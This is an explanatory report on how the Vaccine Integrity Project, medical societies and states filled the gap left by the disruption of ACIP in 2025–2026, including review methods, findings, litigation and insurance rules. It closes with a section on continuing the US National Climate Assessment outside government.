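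While the project was still consulting, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed the 17 ACIP members on 9 June. The project published its final planning report on 31 July. Days later, the health department excluded medical societies from ACIP's work groups, which see unpublished as well as published data. Axios' *Medical organizations bumped from vaccine working groups* (2025) described the project's planned August public meeting as "a kind of shadow ACIP". The project held the meeting as a webinar and presented its first findings on vaccines for the coming winter.

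### Kennedy's reasons and the members' reply

Kennedy gave his reasons in a press release from the health department, HHS (2025), and in a Wall Street Journal article the same day. He said a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence in vaccine science. In the article, which HHS republished, he called ACIP "little more than a rubber stamp" and said it had never recommended against a vaccine. He also objected that its work groups met in private.

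His evidence on conflicts of interest was old. In 2000 a House of Representatives investigation found that the CDC barely enforced its rules. In 1997 eight ACIP members voted on a rotavirus vaccine that was later withdrawn for safety reasons, and four of them had financial ties to companies developing other rotavirus vaccines. In 2009 the department's inspector general found omissions in 97% of members' disclosure forms.

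Those findings show that the CDC once policed conflicts of interest poorly, but not that the 17 sitting members had any. Kennedy wrote that most of them had received substantial funding from drug companies, but he named no one, and CIDRAP News' *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that his statement gave no details of any conflicts. ACIP's rules required members to declare past work with vaccine companies and abstain from votes in which they had a conflict, according to the Associated Press' *Dismissed members of CDC vaccine committee call Kennedy's actions* (2025), though Kennedy considered those safeguards weak. A long run of favourable votes is also weaker evidence against the members than it seems, because ACIP advises on vaccines that the Food and Drug Administration has already approved.

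Kennedy's other reason was that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. This better explains why he removed everyone, because concern about conflicts of interest would have justified removing only the members who had them.

The 17 replied together in the medical journal JAMA on 16 June. *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices at a crossroads* (Asturias, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) argued that the dismissals had left the US vaccine programme "critically weakened" and stripped it of institutional knowledge, ABC News (2025) reported. The 17 also disputed Kennedy's account of public trust, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ousted ACIP members fire back at RFK Jr.'s 'destabilizing' decisions*, and described ACIP's scrutiny of vaccines as among the most stringent in the world.

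In a second article that summer, former members concluded that "no viable pathway exists to fully replace" the committee, PBS reported. They looked for ways to limit the damage, such as having medical societies harmonise their recommendations or an outside auditor check ACIP's. They acknowledged that any substitute would struggle to get the best data.

### Who works on the project

None of the 17 dismissed ACIP members is listed among the project's advisers or in the byline of its 2025 review. The project's direct link to the old committee is Patsy Stinchfield, a nurse practitioner on its board of advisers. She was a voting member of ACIP from 2004 to 2008 and then represented a nursing association there for 15 years.

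Former CDC officials have played a larger part. Former CDC director Rochelle Walensky helped assemble the review team, according to Contagion's *Offering an Alternative to Government Agencies, Vaccine Integrity Project Informs on Vaccinating* (2025). She is also one of the review's senior authors. The project's spokesman, Kevin Griffis, ran the CDC's communications office until he resigned in March 2025. Melinda Wharton, a former senior vaccine official at the CDC, co-wrote the project's 2026 review of Covid-19 vaccines.

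Bruce Gellin, who ran the health department's vaccine programme office from 2002 to 2017, chairs the Vaccine Integrity Project's advisory board. Two Republicans also advise the project: Bill Frist, a surgeon and former Senate majority leader, and Asa Hutchinson, a former governor of Arkansas. Their presence makes it harder to dismiss the project as a Democratic venture, although the board only advises. The project is independent of the government, but another adviser is a senior vice president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which uses the project's reviews and has sued the health department over vaccine policy.

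### One review, step by step

The project's first large review took 12 weeks and covered vaccines against Covid-19, flu and RSV, a respiratory virus that is most dangerous to infants and older people. *Updated Evidence Base for 2025-2026 Covid-19, RSV, and Influenza Immunizations*, by Scott, Abers and colleagues, describes the methods.

1. They chose the questions. For each vaccine, they started from ACIP's last full review and asked what later studies had found. They looked at how common each disease was, how well the vaccines worked, how safe they were and whether people could safely have several at once.
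2. They registered a protocol, a plan of the review's questions and methods, on the public register PROSPERO before they began. Anyone can compare it with the finished paper to see whether the team changed its methods after seeing the results.
3. They searched three databases for studies published up to 31 July 2025. The start dates ranged from August 2023 for flu to August 2024 for RSV. The search produced 17,263 references. Working in pairs, reviewers independently screened them, read 1,406 papers in full and kept 511.
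4. They rated each study's risk of bias. Only 12% of the 511 were randomised trials, and 55% of all the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.
5. They pooled the results where at least three comparable studies had adjusted for differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. They then repeated the calculation without the studies at moderate or high risk of bias, and got similar answers.
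6. They disclosed their support. A foundation grant to the project paid for logistics, the authors otherwise donated their time, and the funder had no role in the research.
7. They presented the results in stages, with the webinar in August, a searchable database of the studies in October and a paper in the New England Journal of Medicine on 29 October. Griffis told Contagion that the project had given its findings to five medical societies while the review was still under way, so the societies did not have to wait for the journal.

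The pooling in step 5 starts from each study's relative risk, which is the risk of going to hospital for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people. Vaccine effectiveness is then:

effectiveness = (1 − relative risk) × 100%

A relative risk of 0.54, for example, gives an effectiveness of 46%. Some studies compare people in hospital with the disease to similar people without it, and use an odds ratio instead of the relative risk.

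The team combined studies with a random-effects method, which allows for a vaccine working better in some places or seasons than in others. The pooled figure is a weighted average of the logarithms of the relative risks, and each study's weight is:

weight = 1 ÷ (*v* + *τ*²)

Here *v* is the study's statistical uncertainty (its variance), and *τ*² measures how much the true effect varies between studies. If the studies all measure the same effect, *τ*² is zero, and large, precise studies get most of the weight. As *τ*² grows, the weights become more equal and the margin of error around the average widens.

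Pooling studies cannot remove a bias that most of them share. People who get vaccinated tend to be healthier and more careful than people who do not. One study in the review linked a Covid-19 vaccine to an 82% lower rate of stroke, too large a difference to credit to the vaccine alone. The same bias could inflate some estimates of protection against Covid-19, even after researchers adjust for age and illness.

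### What the 2025 review found

Covid-19 vaccines that targeted the XBB.1.5 variant cut adults' risk of hospitalization by 46% in the pooled cohort studies, which follow people over time, and by 50% in the pooled case-control studies, which compare patients with and without the disease. They cut the risk by 37% for people with weak immune systems. Flu vaccination reduced hospital admissions by 48% among adults under 65 and 67% among children.

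These percentages are relative, so the practical benefit depends on how common the illness is. In 2023–24 there were about 825 Covid-19 hospital admissions per 100,000 Americans aged 65 and over. The review estimated that vaccination was 56% effective in this age group. If unvaccinated people had faced the average rate, vaccination would have prevented roughly 460 of those 825 admissions while the protection lasted.

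Most of the Covid-19 evidence was already somewhat out of date. The XBB.1.5 vaccines were generally less effective when a later variant, JN.1, was dominant, with effectiveness ranging from 14% to 54% across studies. The review also found no new studies of how well Covid-19 vaccines protect women during pregnancy, although Kennedy had withdrawn the recommendation for healthy pregnant women that May. The new safety studies it found showed no significant link between vaccination and miscarriage, stillbirth or congenital anomalies.

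The team also reported harms. In people aged 60 and over, the RSV vaccine RSVPreF was associated with about 18 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, per million doses. Another study linked high-dose flu vaccine to a slightly higher risk of stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Scott and colleagues wrote that this link merited further investigation.

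The abstract of the accepted manuscript mislabels a rate of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. It gives 1.3 to 3.1 cases per 100,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine "in young males". The figures come from a South Korean study of 3.7 million adolescents, which found 184 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis in 8.1 million doses. Those totals match the quoted rates only if the rates cover both sexes. Because 82% of the cases were male, the rate for boys after the second dose was probably about 5 per 100,000, if boys received half the doses. Myocarditis is still rare at that rate, but the abstract understates the risk for young males, who are affected most.

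### The 2026 reviews with the American Medical Association

In February 2026 the project began a second round of reviews with the American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of doctors. This time medical societies helped from the start to choose the questions, such as whether there were new data on the need for another dose of RSV vaccine (Vaccine Integrity Project, 2026). The AMA helped convene monthly meetings where societies and public health groups reviewed the evidence. Participants were to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, but the project did not say in its announcement whether those with conflicts would have to step aside, as ACIP members with conflicts did for votes.

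JAMA published three reviews on 2 September, covering 299 studies in total, according to Patient Care Online's *Independent Review Supports Respiratory Virus Immunizations for 2026-27 Season* (2026). For Covid-19, Lipson, Senerth and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Safety for the 2026-2027 Respiratory Season*, screened 11,829 references and kept 155. The flu review kept 69 of more than 5,800 studies and the RSV review 75 of more than 2,000, according to an AMA summary. The searches began on 1 August 2025, the day after the previous review's searches ended.

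The table compares the two rounds on protection against hospital admission. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and a range without brackets covers several estimates.

| Immunisation and group | 2025 review | 2026 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine, 65 and over | 56% (51–60) | 53% (37–65) |
| Covid-19 vaccine, 18–64 | 57–58% | 54% (1–78) |
| Flu vaccine, 65 and over | 42% (36–47) | 31% |
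| RSV vaccine, 60 and over | 79% (72–85) | 69–83% |
| RSV vaccine in pregnancy, to protect the infant | 68% (55–78) | 51–70% |
| Nirsevimab, an RSV antibody for infants | 79–83% | 64–93% |

The results are broadly consistent, but some are much less certain than others. The 2026 estimate for Covid-19 vaccines in adults under 65 ranges from almost no protection to 78%. The lower flu figure comes from a different set of studies, so it does not show that the vaccine got worse.

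The new round partly filled the gap on pregnancy. Lipson and colleagues reported that Covid-19 vaccination was associated with 58% fewer emergency or urgent care visits for the disease among pregnant women, and with about half as many hospital contacts among their babies in the first two months.

The reviewers found no new safety concerns in studies that had a comparison group. Another 38 Covid-19 studies had no comparison group, so they could record illnesses after vaccination but not show whether these were more common than usual. The question of another RSV dose remained open. One study found weaker protection 12 to 18 months after vaccination than in the first season, but another found no significant difference.

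The AMA, a partner in the work, owns JAMA. The journal's editors make their own decisions, but publication there is slightly weaker evidence of independent approval than the previous year's publication in the New England Journal of Medicine.

### Vaccines for children

The project has also reviewed vaccines that Kennedy's new ACIP members were questioning. On 2 December 2025, two days before ACIP met to discuss giving hepatitis B vaccine at birth, the project published a report on the subject. It also sent the committee a public comment. ACIP nevertheless voted at the meeting to drop its long-standing recommendation that all newborns receive the vaccine.

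By February 2026 the Vaccine Integrity Project was reviewing the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. ACIP had set up a work group to re-examine the same vaccine, according to *AMA Joins VIP On Vaccine Review Alternative To ACIP* (Office of Rep. Schrier, 2026). The project's *Evidence Reviews* page now includes HPV, as well as Tdap (tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough) vaccination in pregnancy. In September the project announced reviews of meningococcal and pneumococcal vaccines for children and young adults.

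A rival body that follows the official committee's agenda can respond to the committee quickly, but it lets its opponents choose the subjects. This is less of a problem for the respiratory reviews, because new vaccines and data arrive every year.

### Evidence without recommendations

Jake Scott of Stanford University, the lead author of the 2025 review, told Contagion that the team had kept to the data because recommendations involve other considerations. At a September 2026 briefing reported by Fierce Healthcare, Gellin said that the project answers doctors' questions about the evidence, and the societies use the answers to advise their members and patients.

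Separating the evidence review from the recommendations has practical advantages. Paediatricians and obstetricians know their own patients, and their societies can add data on particular groups. Societies that disagree about who should have a vaccine can still rely on the same review. The separation also protects the project's credibility, because readers can accept its figures without agreeing with any society's policy.

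The 2025 review did not cover cost, feasibility or equity, all of which ACIP considered. Each society now has to weigh these factors itself before making recommendations, so patients may get different advice from different societies.

The project has not been an entirely neutral reviewer either. Gellin said that its job was "not to defend vaccines", yet its stated mission is to safeguard vaccine use. Slides from the Vaccine Integrity Project (2025) list commentaries it published alongside its scientific work, including one about Kennedy's "reckless firing" of the ACIP members. Griffis also came close to making a recommendation by saying that the 2025 review found no data to support changing ACIP's earlier Covid-19 guidelines.

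In Pielke's terms, the project is a science arbiter in its reviews and an issue advocate in its commentaries. It advocates openly, and critics can use its public protocols and searchable data to check whether the advocacy has affected the reviews. But someone who reads a commentary first may well doubt the reviews.

### "Will never replace ACIP"

When the project and the AMA announced their partnership in February 2026, they said the ACIP system had "effectively collapsed". Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "categorically false". He said that ACIP "continues to remain the nation's advisory body" and that outside groups' analyses confused Americans and did not "replace or supersede" the federal process.

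Nixon was right about the law, and ACIP had voted only two months earlier, so "collapsed" was an exaggeration at the time, though it soon became accurate. In March, a court blocked the changes to ACIP's membership, and in June the Vaccine Integrity Project stated that the committee did not exist. Kennedy wrote that month that the government's appeal sought "to restore a functioning ACIP", according to Contagion (2026).

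Osterholm agrees with Nixon that the project is no substitute. "The VIP program will never replace ACIP," he said in September 2026 (quoted in beSpacific's *Vaccine Integrity Project, American Medical Association review COVID, flu, and RSV vaccines*, 2026). He called it a "stopgap measure", although in February the project had promised a "durable" process.

The project's reviews can match much of ACIP's published evidence, but ACIP also reached its decisions as one committee in a public forum. ACIP held three regular meetings a year, webcast them live and published the slides, according to MVEC, an Australian vaccine education centre. CDC directors almost always accepted its votes. Scott and colleagues list not having ACIP's unpublished safety data as one limit of their review.

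The project is studying how a future government could rebuild the federal process. It is consulting former ACIP members, former CDC staff, insurers, manufacturers and patients about independence, conflicts of interest and how to protect the committee when administrations change. It also intends to consider options beyond restoring the old ACIP, which critics said was too slow to listen to dissent. It planned to publish the options in late 2026.

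## Who acts on vaccine advice from outside the US government

Medical societies turn the Vaccine Integrity Project's reviews into recommendations, but these do not come with the four main legal effects of ACIP's advice. Since 2025 many states have tied some of these effects to other sources of advice, but two depend wholly or partly on Congress.

| Hook | What ACIP's advice does | Who can tie it to another source |
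|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Obliges most plans to cover a vaccine without charge | Congress, or a state for the plans it regulates |
| Vaccines for Children | Puts a vaccine on the list that the federal government buys for eligible children | Congress |
| Pharmacists' powers | In many states, determines which vaccines pharmacists may give without a prescription | Each state |
| School requirements | Gives states a starting point for their own lists | Each state |

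States can regulate the policies that insurance companies sell. But many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and a 1974 federal law prevents states from telling these "self-funded" plans what to cover. Most Americans with insurance through a job are in such plans. States have even less control over Vaccines for Children, which serves more than half of American children according to CIDRAP's *The Storm Before the Storm* (2026). A state that wants to provide a vaccine beyond those on ACIP's list has to pay for it.

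A vaccine can lose its routine recommendation but keep its insurance coverage. Insurers must still cover vaccines that ACIP recommends under "shared clinical decision-making", in which doctor and patient decide case by case. Kennedy's appointees chose this category for the birth dose of hepatitis B vaccine when the mother tests negative for the virus. This partly supports Kennedy's statement, quoted in ContagionLive's *Initiatives Look to Strengthen Vaccine Policy and Governance in US* (2026), that his changes "preserved access and coverage". But the category does not protect coverage when the CDC withdraws a recommendation completely, or when ACIP is not there to make one.

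### American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy

ACIP stopped meeting because of a lawsuit by the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for US children's doctors, and other medical groups. On 16 March 2026 a federal district judge, Brian Murphy, ruled largely in their favour. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, describes three parts of the order:

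- Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving on ACIP. He found that Kennedy had ignored FACA's requirement of balance and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people.
- He blocked the CDC's decision of 5 January to cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children, which would have fallen from 17 to 11.
- He set aside the votes that ACIP had taken under Kennedy, including those on hepatitis B and Covid-19 vaccines.

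The government appealed only the part of the decision about the appointees, so the older childhood schedule stands while the case continues, whatever the appeals court decides.

That court, the First Circuit in Boston, heard the appeal on 6 October. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, said ACIP could not meet because the judge might block any new members too. The medical groups' lawyer, Andrew Pincus, said the order protected public health, but some of the judges doubted the order's legal basis. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". No decision had been reported by early December, so Murphy's order was still the latest ruling.

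Each side blames the other for the lack of a working committee. In June Kennedy asked the court to hurry and said the academy had opposed the request. *RFK Jr. Fired His Vaccine Panel* (Clementine, 2026) summarizes a Guardian report in which experts said nothing prevented Kennedy from nominating qualified people through the proper process. The health department has since opened nominations until 31 December 2026. This weakens the claim that the order leaves Kennedy unable to act, although new appointees could still face a challenge.

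### New charters and executive orders

While the appeal was pending, Kennedy issued a new charter for ACIP in April and another on 19 May. The second removed some of the April wording, but CIDRAP judged in a June update that it still left him in full control of the committee's membership and meetings. Rochelle Walensky later described a June charter that narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines and emphasised other ways to prevent disease.

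CIDRAP also reported complaints that a rewritten charter had loosened the requirement for vaccine expertise. Emily Hilliard, a health department spokeswoman, said the changes clarified the committee's role and preserved its mission. Richard Hughes, a lawyer for the academy, said they were an attempt "to make things look better on paper" and did not fix the problems raised in the lawsuit. Hughes is not a neutral source, but new wording could not by itself make the 13 appointees better qualified.

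On 29 May President Trump ordered the CDC and ACIP to treat a health department assessment from December 2025 as a "guiding resource" and to align the childhood schedule with "best practices from peer-developed countries". A second executive order, on 10 August, recommended fewer vaccines for most children and called on parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. It also favoured splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three, although no company makes separate versions for the US market.

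CIDRAP's *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles* said the August order changed nothing for doctors and families because it was not a law. That is right about the laws tied to ACIP's recommendations, but the government can still change its own advice without ACIP. On 23 September the health department rewrote the CDC's guidance for doctors on Covid-19 vaccines, as CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* reported.

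ACIP had cancelled two meetings by early October and was likely to cancel a third. In November, IDSA Reporter listed questions that Walensky said ACIP had yet to answer, including questions about an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak and the use of a new mRNA flu vaccine in older adults. Because nominations are open until the end of the year, ACIP is unlikely to answer them before 2027.

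### What societies and states have taken over

Medical societies have filled most of the gap in advice. In June 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists published its own schedule for pregnancy, which 13 other organisations endorsed. It recommends routine flu, Covid-19, RSV and Tdap vaccines. According to CIDRAP, the CDC had withdrawn its recommendations for the flu and Covid-19 vaccines in December 2025, although Kennedy had announced the Covid-19 change that May. The American Academy of Pediatrics issued flu advice in August. On 2 September several societies published joint guidelines on vaccines for the coming winter. In *Medical groups offer vaccine guidance to fill federal vacuum*, Stein (2026) linked the guidelines to an unprecedented absence of federal guidance.

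States then decide whether to act on this advice. KFF counted 30 states that had announced by 11 August 2026 that they no longer relied only on the CDC for childhood vaccine recommendations. CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* cites a New York Times analysis which found that only a dozen states had passed laws to protect childhood vaccine recommendations in the year to July. These laws are more likely to last than the announcements, which a new governor can easily reverse. Some states without new laws may have changed binding regulations instead.

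California's September 2025 law takes ACIP's recommendations as they stood on 1 January 2025 as a baseline and lets the state health department change them after considering the advice of medical societies. The same law requires state-regulated insurers to cover the vaccines on the resulting list and allows pharmacists to give them.

California also belongs to the West Coast Health Alliance, which it formed that month with Oregon, Washington and Hawaii. Several north-eastern states, including New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, announced the Northeast Public Health Collaborative soon afterwards. Both groups coordinate their members' vaccine advice, but neither can make law, so each state has to give the advice legal effect itself.

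The first visible trouble arose because many states' rules tied pharmacists' powers to ACIP's advice. In late August 2025, before ACIP had recommended the new Covid-19 vaccines, the pharmacy chain CVS said it could not yet offer them in Massachusetts, Nevada and New Mexico, and that customers in more than a dozen other states would need a prescription. Within days Massachusetts allowed pharmacists to follow the state health department instead. States can fix this problem quickly because they write the rules themselves.

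School requirements have changed less. The New York Times counted more than 400 state measures on vaccines in the year to July 2026, of which 209 aimed to weaken the rules or undermine trust. Nine of the bills became law, and no state abolished its core requirements, although Arizona and New Hampshire came close. The federal courts may pose a greater threat. In *Miller v. McDonald*, Amish parents are challenging New York's refusal to grant religious exemptions. If they win in the Supreme Court, every state could be forced to allow such exemptions.

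The state laws are stronger evidence of influence than any that exists for the Climate Council or Independent SAGE, because some of them name the outside source that officials are to consult. That influence belongs mainly to the medical societies, which were advising doctors on vaccines long before 2025, so states did not have to trust a new organisation.

### What nobody outside government can add

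Insurers can also choose to follow other advice. In September 2025 their trade association, AHIP, promised that its members would keep covering, at no cost to patients, every vaccine that ACIP had recommended as of 1 September 2025. The original promise runs through 31 December 2026.

California's baseline, AHIP's promise and, in effect, Murphy's order all preserve an older ACIP list. They work well for established vaccines but do much less for new ones, such as the flu vaccine that Walensky mentioned, Moderna's mRNA vaccine, which the Food and Drug Administration approved for people aged 50 and over in August 2026. Clementine describes a 63-year-old man with asthma, Ron Kroening, whose doctor recommended it. Kroening had to pay $40 because, his insurer explained, it was not an ACIP vaccine. He used to work on immunisation for the state of Oklahoma and said a charge like that would put people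 off.

One man's bill does not show how common such charges are, but the law makes them likely to continue. Insurers have at least a year after a recommendation before they must cover a vaccine, and the duty then begins with the next plan year, which usually starts in January. (Covid-19 vaccines have a much shorter deadline.) The consequences for the Moderna vaccine are as follows:

- If ACIP recommended it in December 2026, the year would end in December 2027 and cover would start in January 2028.
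- If ACIP recommended it in late January 2027, the year would end in late January 2028, after most plans had begun their new year. Cover would start in January 2029.

A delay of a few weeks can therefore deprive patients of a full year of guaranteed cover. The health department is taking nominations until 31 December, so the later date is now much more likely. The CDC has had a confirmed director since August, but the director has no ACIP recommendation to adopt.

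### One vaccine in two states

CIDRAP contrasts Maryland with Texas, which has no law separating its vaccine policy from the CDC's. A pregnant woman seeking a flu vaccine in either state this winter would get conflicting advice, because the obstetricians' society recommends it and the CDC no longer does.

1. **Advice.** In Maryland, a woman whose obstetrician works with a major academic hospital will probably hear that she should have it. In Texas, a doctor who follows only the CDC may not recommend it. But Texas doctors are free to follow their society, so the choice of doctor may matter as much as the state.
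2. **Access.** The vaccine is still approved, and a doctor can give it in either state. A pharmacist may have to ask for a prescription if state rules refer only to the CDC's recommendations.
3. **Payment.** If the CDC's withdrawal has ended the federal duty to cover the vaccine, a state that follows the society can impose its own duty on the plans it regulates. It cannot do so for a self-funded employer plan. Women in such plans have the same legal protection in both states.

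AHIP's promise should cover both women until the end of December, because flu vaccination in pregnancy was on the list on 1 September 2025. After that, their insurers may still pay, since a flu vaccine costs far less than a hospital stay. But if no state or federal rule requires a woman's plan to cover the vaccine, her insurer would decide.

Where a family lives matters less if the child qualifies for Vaccines for Children. While Murphy's order stands, the programme can keep supplying the vaccines that Kennedy's CDC tried to drop from the routine schedule, but neither Maryland nor Texas can make it supply a new one. State law matters more for pharmacy access and consent. Iowa now requires a parent's permission before a teenager can get the HPV vaccine, and Maine lets pharmacists give it to children without a prescription.

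No one yet knows whether these differences have changed how many people get vaccinated. The CVS restrictions and Kroening's bill show that people faced obstacles, but not that they missed vaccinations as a result. A simple comparison of states would be misleading, because the states that have moved away from the CDC tend to share the same politics, and their residents' attitudes to vaccines probably differed from those in other states before 2025.

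### Do rival schedules divide authority?

The health department's complaint that outside groups confuse Americans has some merit. A patient may now get one recommendation from the CDC and another from a doctor, while the pharmacist and the insurer follow other lists. CIDRAP calls the result "for lack of a better term, chaos"; it hosts the Vaccine Integrity Project and so has a stake in the argument.

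The societies reply that the government caused the confusion. They issued their September guidelines together in the hope of reducing it, according to PBS News' *Top U.S. doctors offer updated flu and COVID vaccine recommendations* (2026). Their reply is convincing for this winter's vaccines, because ACIP had made no recommendations for them to contradict. Without these guidelines, doctors would have had less advice and no more agreement. The reply is weaker for the childhood schedule and vaccination during pregnancy, where the societies openly disagree with federal officials and patients have to decide whom to believe.

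Letting states choose whose vaccine advice to follow carries a longer-term danger, because a state could choose a source that opposes vaccines instead of the American Academy of Pediatrics. Some states have already tied their recommendations to the judgement of their own health officer, who may be replaced after an election. Even if ACIP were restored with excellent members, some states might keep choosing their own sources. CIDRAP still considers departing from the CDC's recommendations the best option for now, and it probably is for a state that wants its residents to follow the older schedule.

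### Plans to repair or replace ACIP

The Vaccine Integrity Project's study of how to rebuild the federal process compares different kinds of advisory committee. In June 2026 the Evidence Collective announced a companion project, Rebuilding Vaccine Governance, on the wider system for communicating recommendations and putting them into practice. The plan is to conduct research, surveys, focus groups and community listening sessions with parents and business leaders as well as doctors, scientists and policymakers.

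The second project addresses a weakness of the first. Experts can design a committee that other experts would trust, but several states have shown they will ignore official advice that their voters or politicians dislike. Listening to parents before settling the design might help, if the organisers also hear from people who welcomed Kennedy's changes.

Any new design also has to deal with the health secretary's power to appoint ACIP's members and sign its charter. Congress could instead set the members' qualifications and terms by law, much as a dedicated Act protects Australia's Climate Change Authority. But that protection would make the committee harder to reform if it ever became the "rubber stamp" that Kennedy accused ACIP of being.

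## Continuing the US National Climate Assessment outside government, 2017 to 2026

The National Climate Assessment, the US government's main report on climate change, does not trigger legal obligations as vaccine advice does. Congress requires the government to write it but does not oblige anyone to act on it. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires an assessment to go to the president and Congress at least every four years. Each assessment must discuss the scientific uncertainties, analyse the effects on subjects from farming to human health, and project the main trends for the next 25 to 100 years, according to Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026).

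The U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP), a program of more than a dozen federal agencies, has published five assessments, in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–18 and 2023. Hundreds of scientists from inside and outside government write and review them. Waldman (2025), in *It's the gold standard of US climate research*, reports that the assessments help shape environmental rules, legislation and infrastructure projects. In Mother Jones' *After Trump Kills the National Climate Assessment*, Katharine Hayhoe, an author of several editions, gave the size of storm sewers and the growth of flood zones as examples of what is at stake.

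The Act sets out what an assessment must cover, but the government chooses who writes it.

### A committee that lost its charter and finished its report

The first group to carry on outside government was a 15-member committee that advised on the assessment but did not write it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the White House science office set it up in 2016 to make the assessment more useful to people such as road engineers and city planners. They wanted a "sustained" assessment, a continuing service to replace one huge report every few years. The Trump administration let the committee's charter expire in August 2017, as State of the Planet's *Climate Advisory Panel Disbanded by Trump Is Revived* recounts.

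The committee's chair, Richard Moss, moved to Columbia University's Earth Institute in January 2018. The institute supplied offices, staff support and money, and New York State and the American Meteorological Society (AMS) also provided funding. Ten of the 15 members initially agreed to return. Twelve eventually did, along with eight new experts, according to PreventionWeb's *USA*.

In their 2019 report, *Evaluating Knowledge to Support Climate Action*, Moss, Avery and colleagues observed that many communities had plans for adapting to climate change but got stuck carrying them out. They proposed a consortium outside the federal government that would compare projects facing the same problem, find out which methods worked and help users choose suitable climate data. They did not want it to replace federal science, which they called "paramount".

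Moss told Weather Underground that the cancellation had given members more time to talk to people in communities. The committee disbanded after it reported, having completed the task the government gave it.

Some members immediately founded a successor, the Science for Climate Action Network (SCAN). State of the Planet's *Climate Panel Disbanded by Trump, Now Regrouped, Releases Report* lists the network's next steps as finding partners, raising money and choosing its first projects. The Aspen Global Change Institute, a research organisation that works with the network, describes it in *Science for Climate Action Network (SCAN)* as a "community of practice" in which scientists and practitioners share ways of managing climate risk. Its founders explained in Eos' *Bridging the Gap with the Science for Climate Action Network* that they meant it to build on the official assessments. It therefore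 could not readily replace the next assessment when the government stopped work on it.

### Four hundred authors dismissed, one paper published

On 28 April 2025 the second Trump administration emailed about 400 people writing the sixth assessment to release them from their roles. It said it was reevaluating the report's scope. They had been working for almost a year on the report, which was due in early 2028.

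Four days later, AMS and the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society for Earth and space scientists, invited papers for a joint collection on climate change in the United States. Schrader (2025), in *Scientists team up to publish climate assessment gutted by Trump*, reported that 29 journals were participating. The societies already published these journals, although some news reports implied that they were new.

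The formal call for papers followed on 25 September, according to AGU (2025). Researchers propose a paper, and the organisers screen the proposal and pick a suitable journal, which then peer-reviews the manuscript. Authors who have lost a job or a grant can ask for lower fees or none. The call has no closing date.

By 22 September 2026, almost 17 months after the first announcement, AGU and AMS's *U.S. Climate Collection* listed only one published paper, a commentary that had appeared in two journals. It has 175 authors, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers call for urgent overhaul of U.S. climate assessments*. The first three, Melissa Kenney, Robert Kopp and Constantine Samaras, are among the collection's five lead organisers. The commentary sets out research priorities for future assessments and does not survey the effects of climate change on the country.

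Some of the delay is normal, since the societies took nearly five months to issue the formal call and peer review takes months more. But they had promised to sustain the "momentum" of the sixth assessment, and the effort has produced only one commentary.

### Why a collection is not an assessment

AGU and AMS said in their first announcement that the collection "does not replace the NCA". They describe it as a set of papers to inform future assessments and "not itself an assessment".

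The 1990 Act lists the subjects an assessment must cover, so the organisers have to find authors for each of them. A collection depends on what researchers offer, so it could end up with ten papers on sea level and none on farming.

The authors of an assessment also have to agree on how sure they are. The fifth assessment used four levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Evidence | Agreement among experts |
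|---|---|---|
| Very high | Strong | High consensus |
| High | Moderate | Medium consensus |
| Medium | Suggestive | Competing schools of thought |
| Low | Inconclusive | Disagreement, or few opinions |

In the National Climate Assessment, authors chose a confidence level for a finding and justified it in a "traceable account", so a mayor could see which warnings were well established and which were tentative. In a collection of papers, nobody has to reconcile a paper that predicts worse droughts in a region with one that doesn't.

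The federal government approves each National Climate Assessment before publication. NOAA's *Availability for Public Comment on the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* lists the last steps as public comment, review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and clearance by federal agencies. A journal's reviewers can check a paper's methods, but they cannot commit the government to its findings. The first Trump administration published the fourth assessment, which warned of "substantial net damage" to the economy without further large cuts in emissions. The warning was harder to dismiss as partisan because that administration had not wanted to give it.

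### The nature assessment that became an independent report

Another group of dismissed authors continued their project as a single report. In 2022 President Biden ordered a National Nature Assessment, covering the country's land, water and wildlife and their value to people. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025). The team was then weeks from delivering its first draft.

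The director, Phil Levin, and his colleagues continued the project as United by Nature, which they later renamed The Nature Record. Federal employees had to leave the project. Funders included the Walton Family Foundation and the Doris Duke Foundation, according to Northeastern University (2026). A charity, the Resources Legacy Fund, receives and manages the project's money as its fiscal sponsor. The Nature Record's *Reintroducing Our Project* thanks the charity for "a strong foundation".

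In March 2026 the team published an 868-page draft by more than 170 experts and invited comments until 30 May, according to the University of Washington's *Assessment of nature in the US now available for public comment* (2026). The draft describes a long history of habitat loss and some recoveries, such as fish returning to rivers after dams were removed. The National Academies reviewed it, as they had the official climate assessment, and published their comments in *Review of the Draft U.S. National Assessment by The Nature Record* (2026). The team planned to release the final version online that autumn and as a book with MIT Press in 2027, according to the University of Georgia's *Putting America's nature on the record*.

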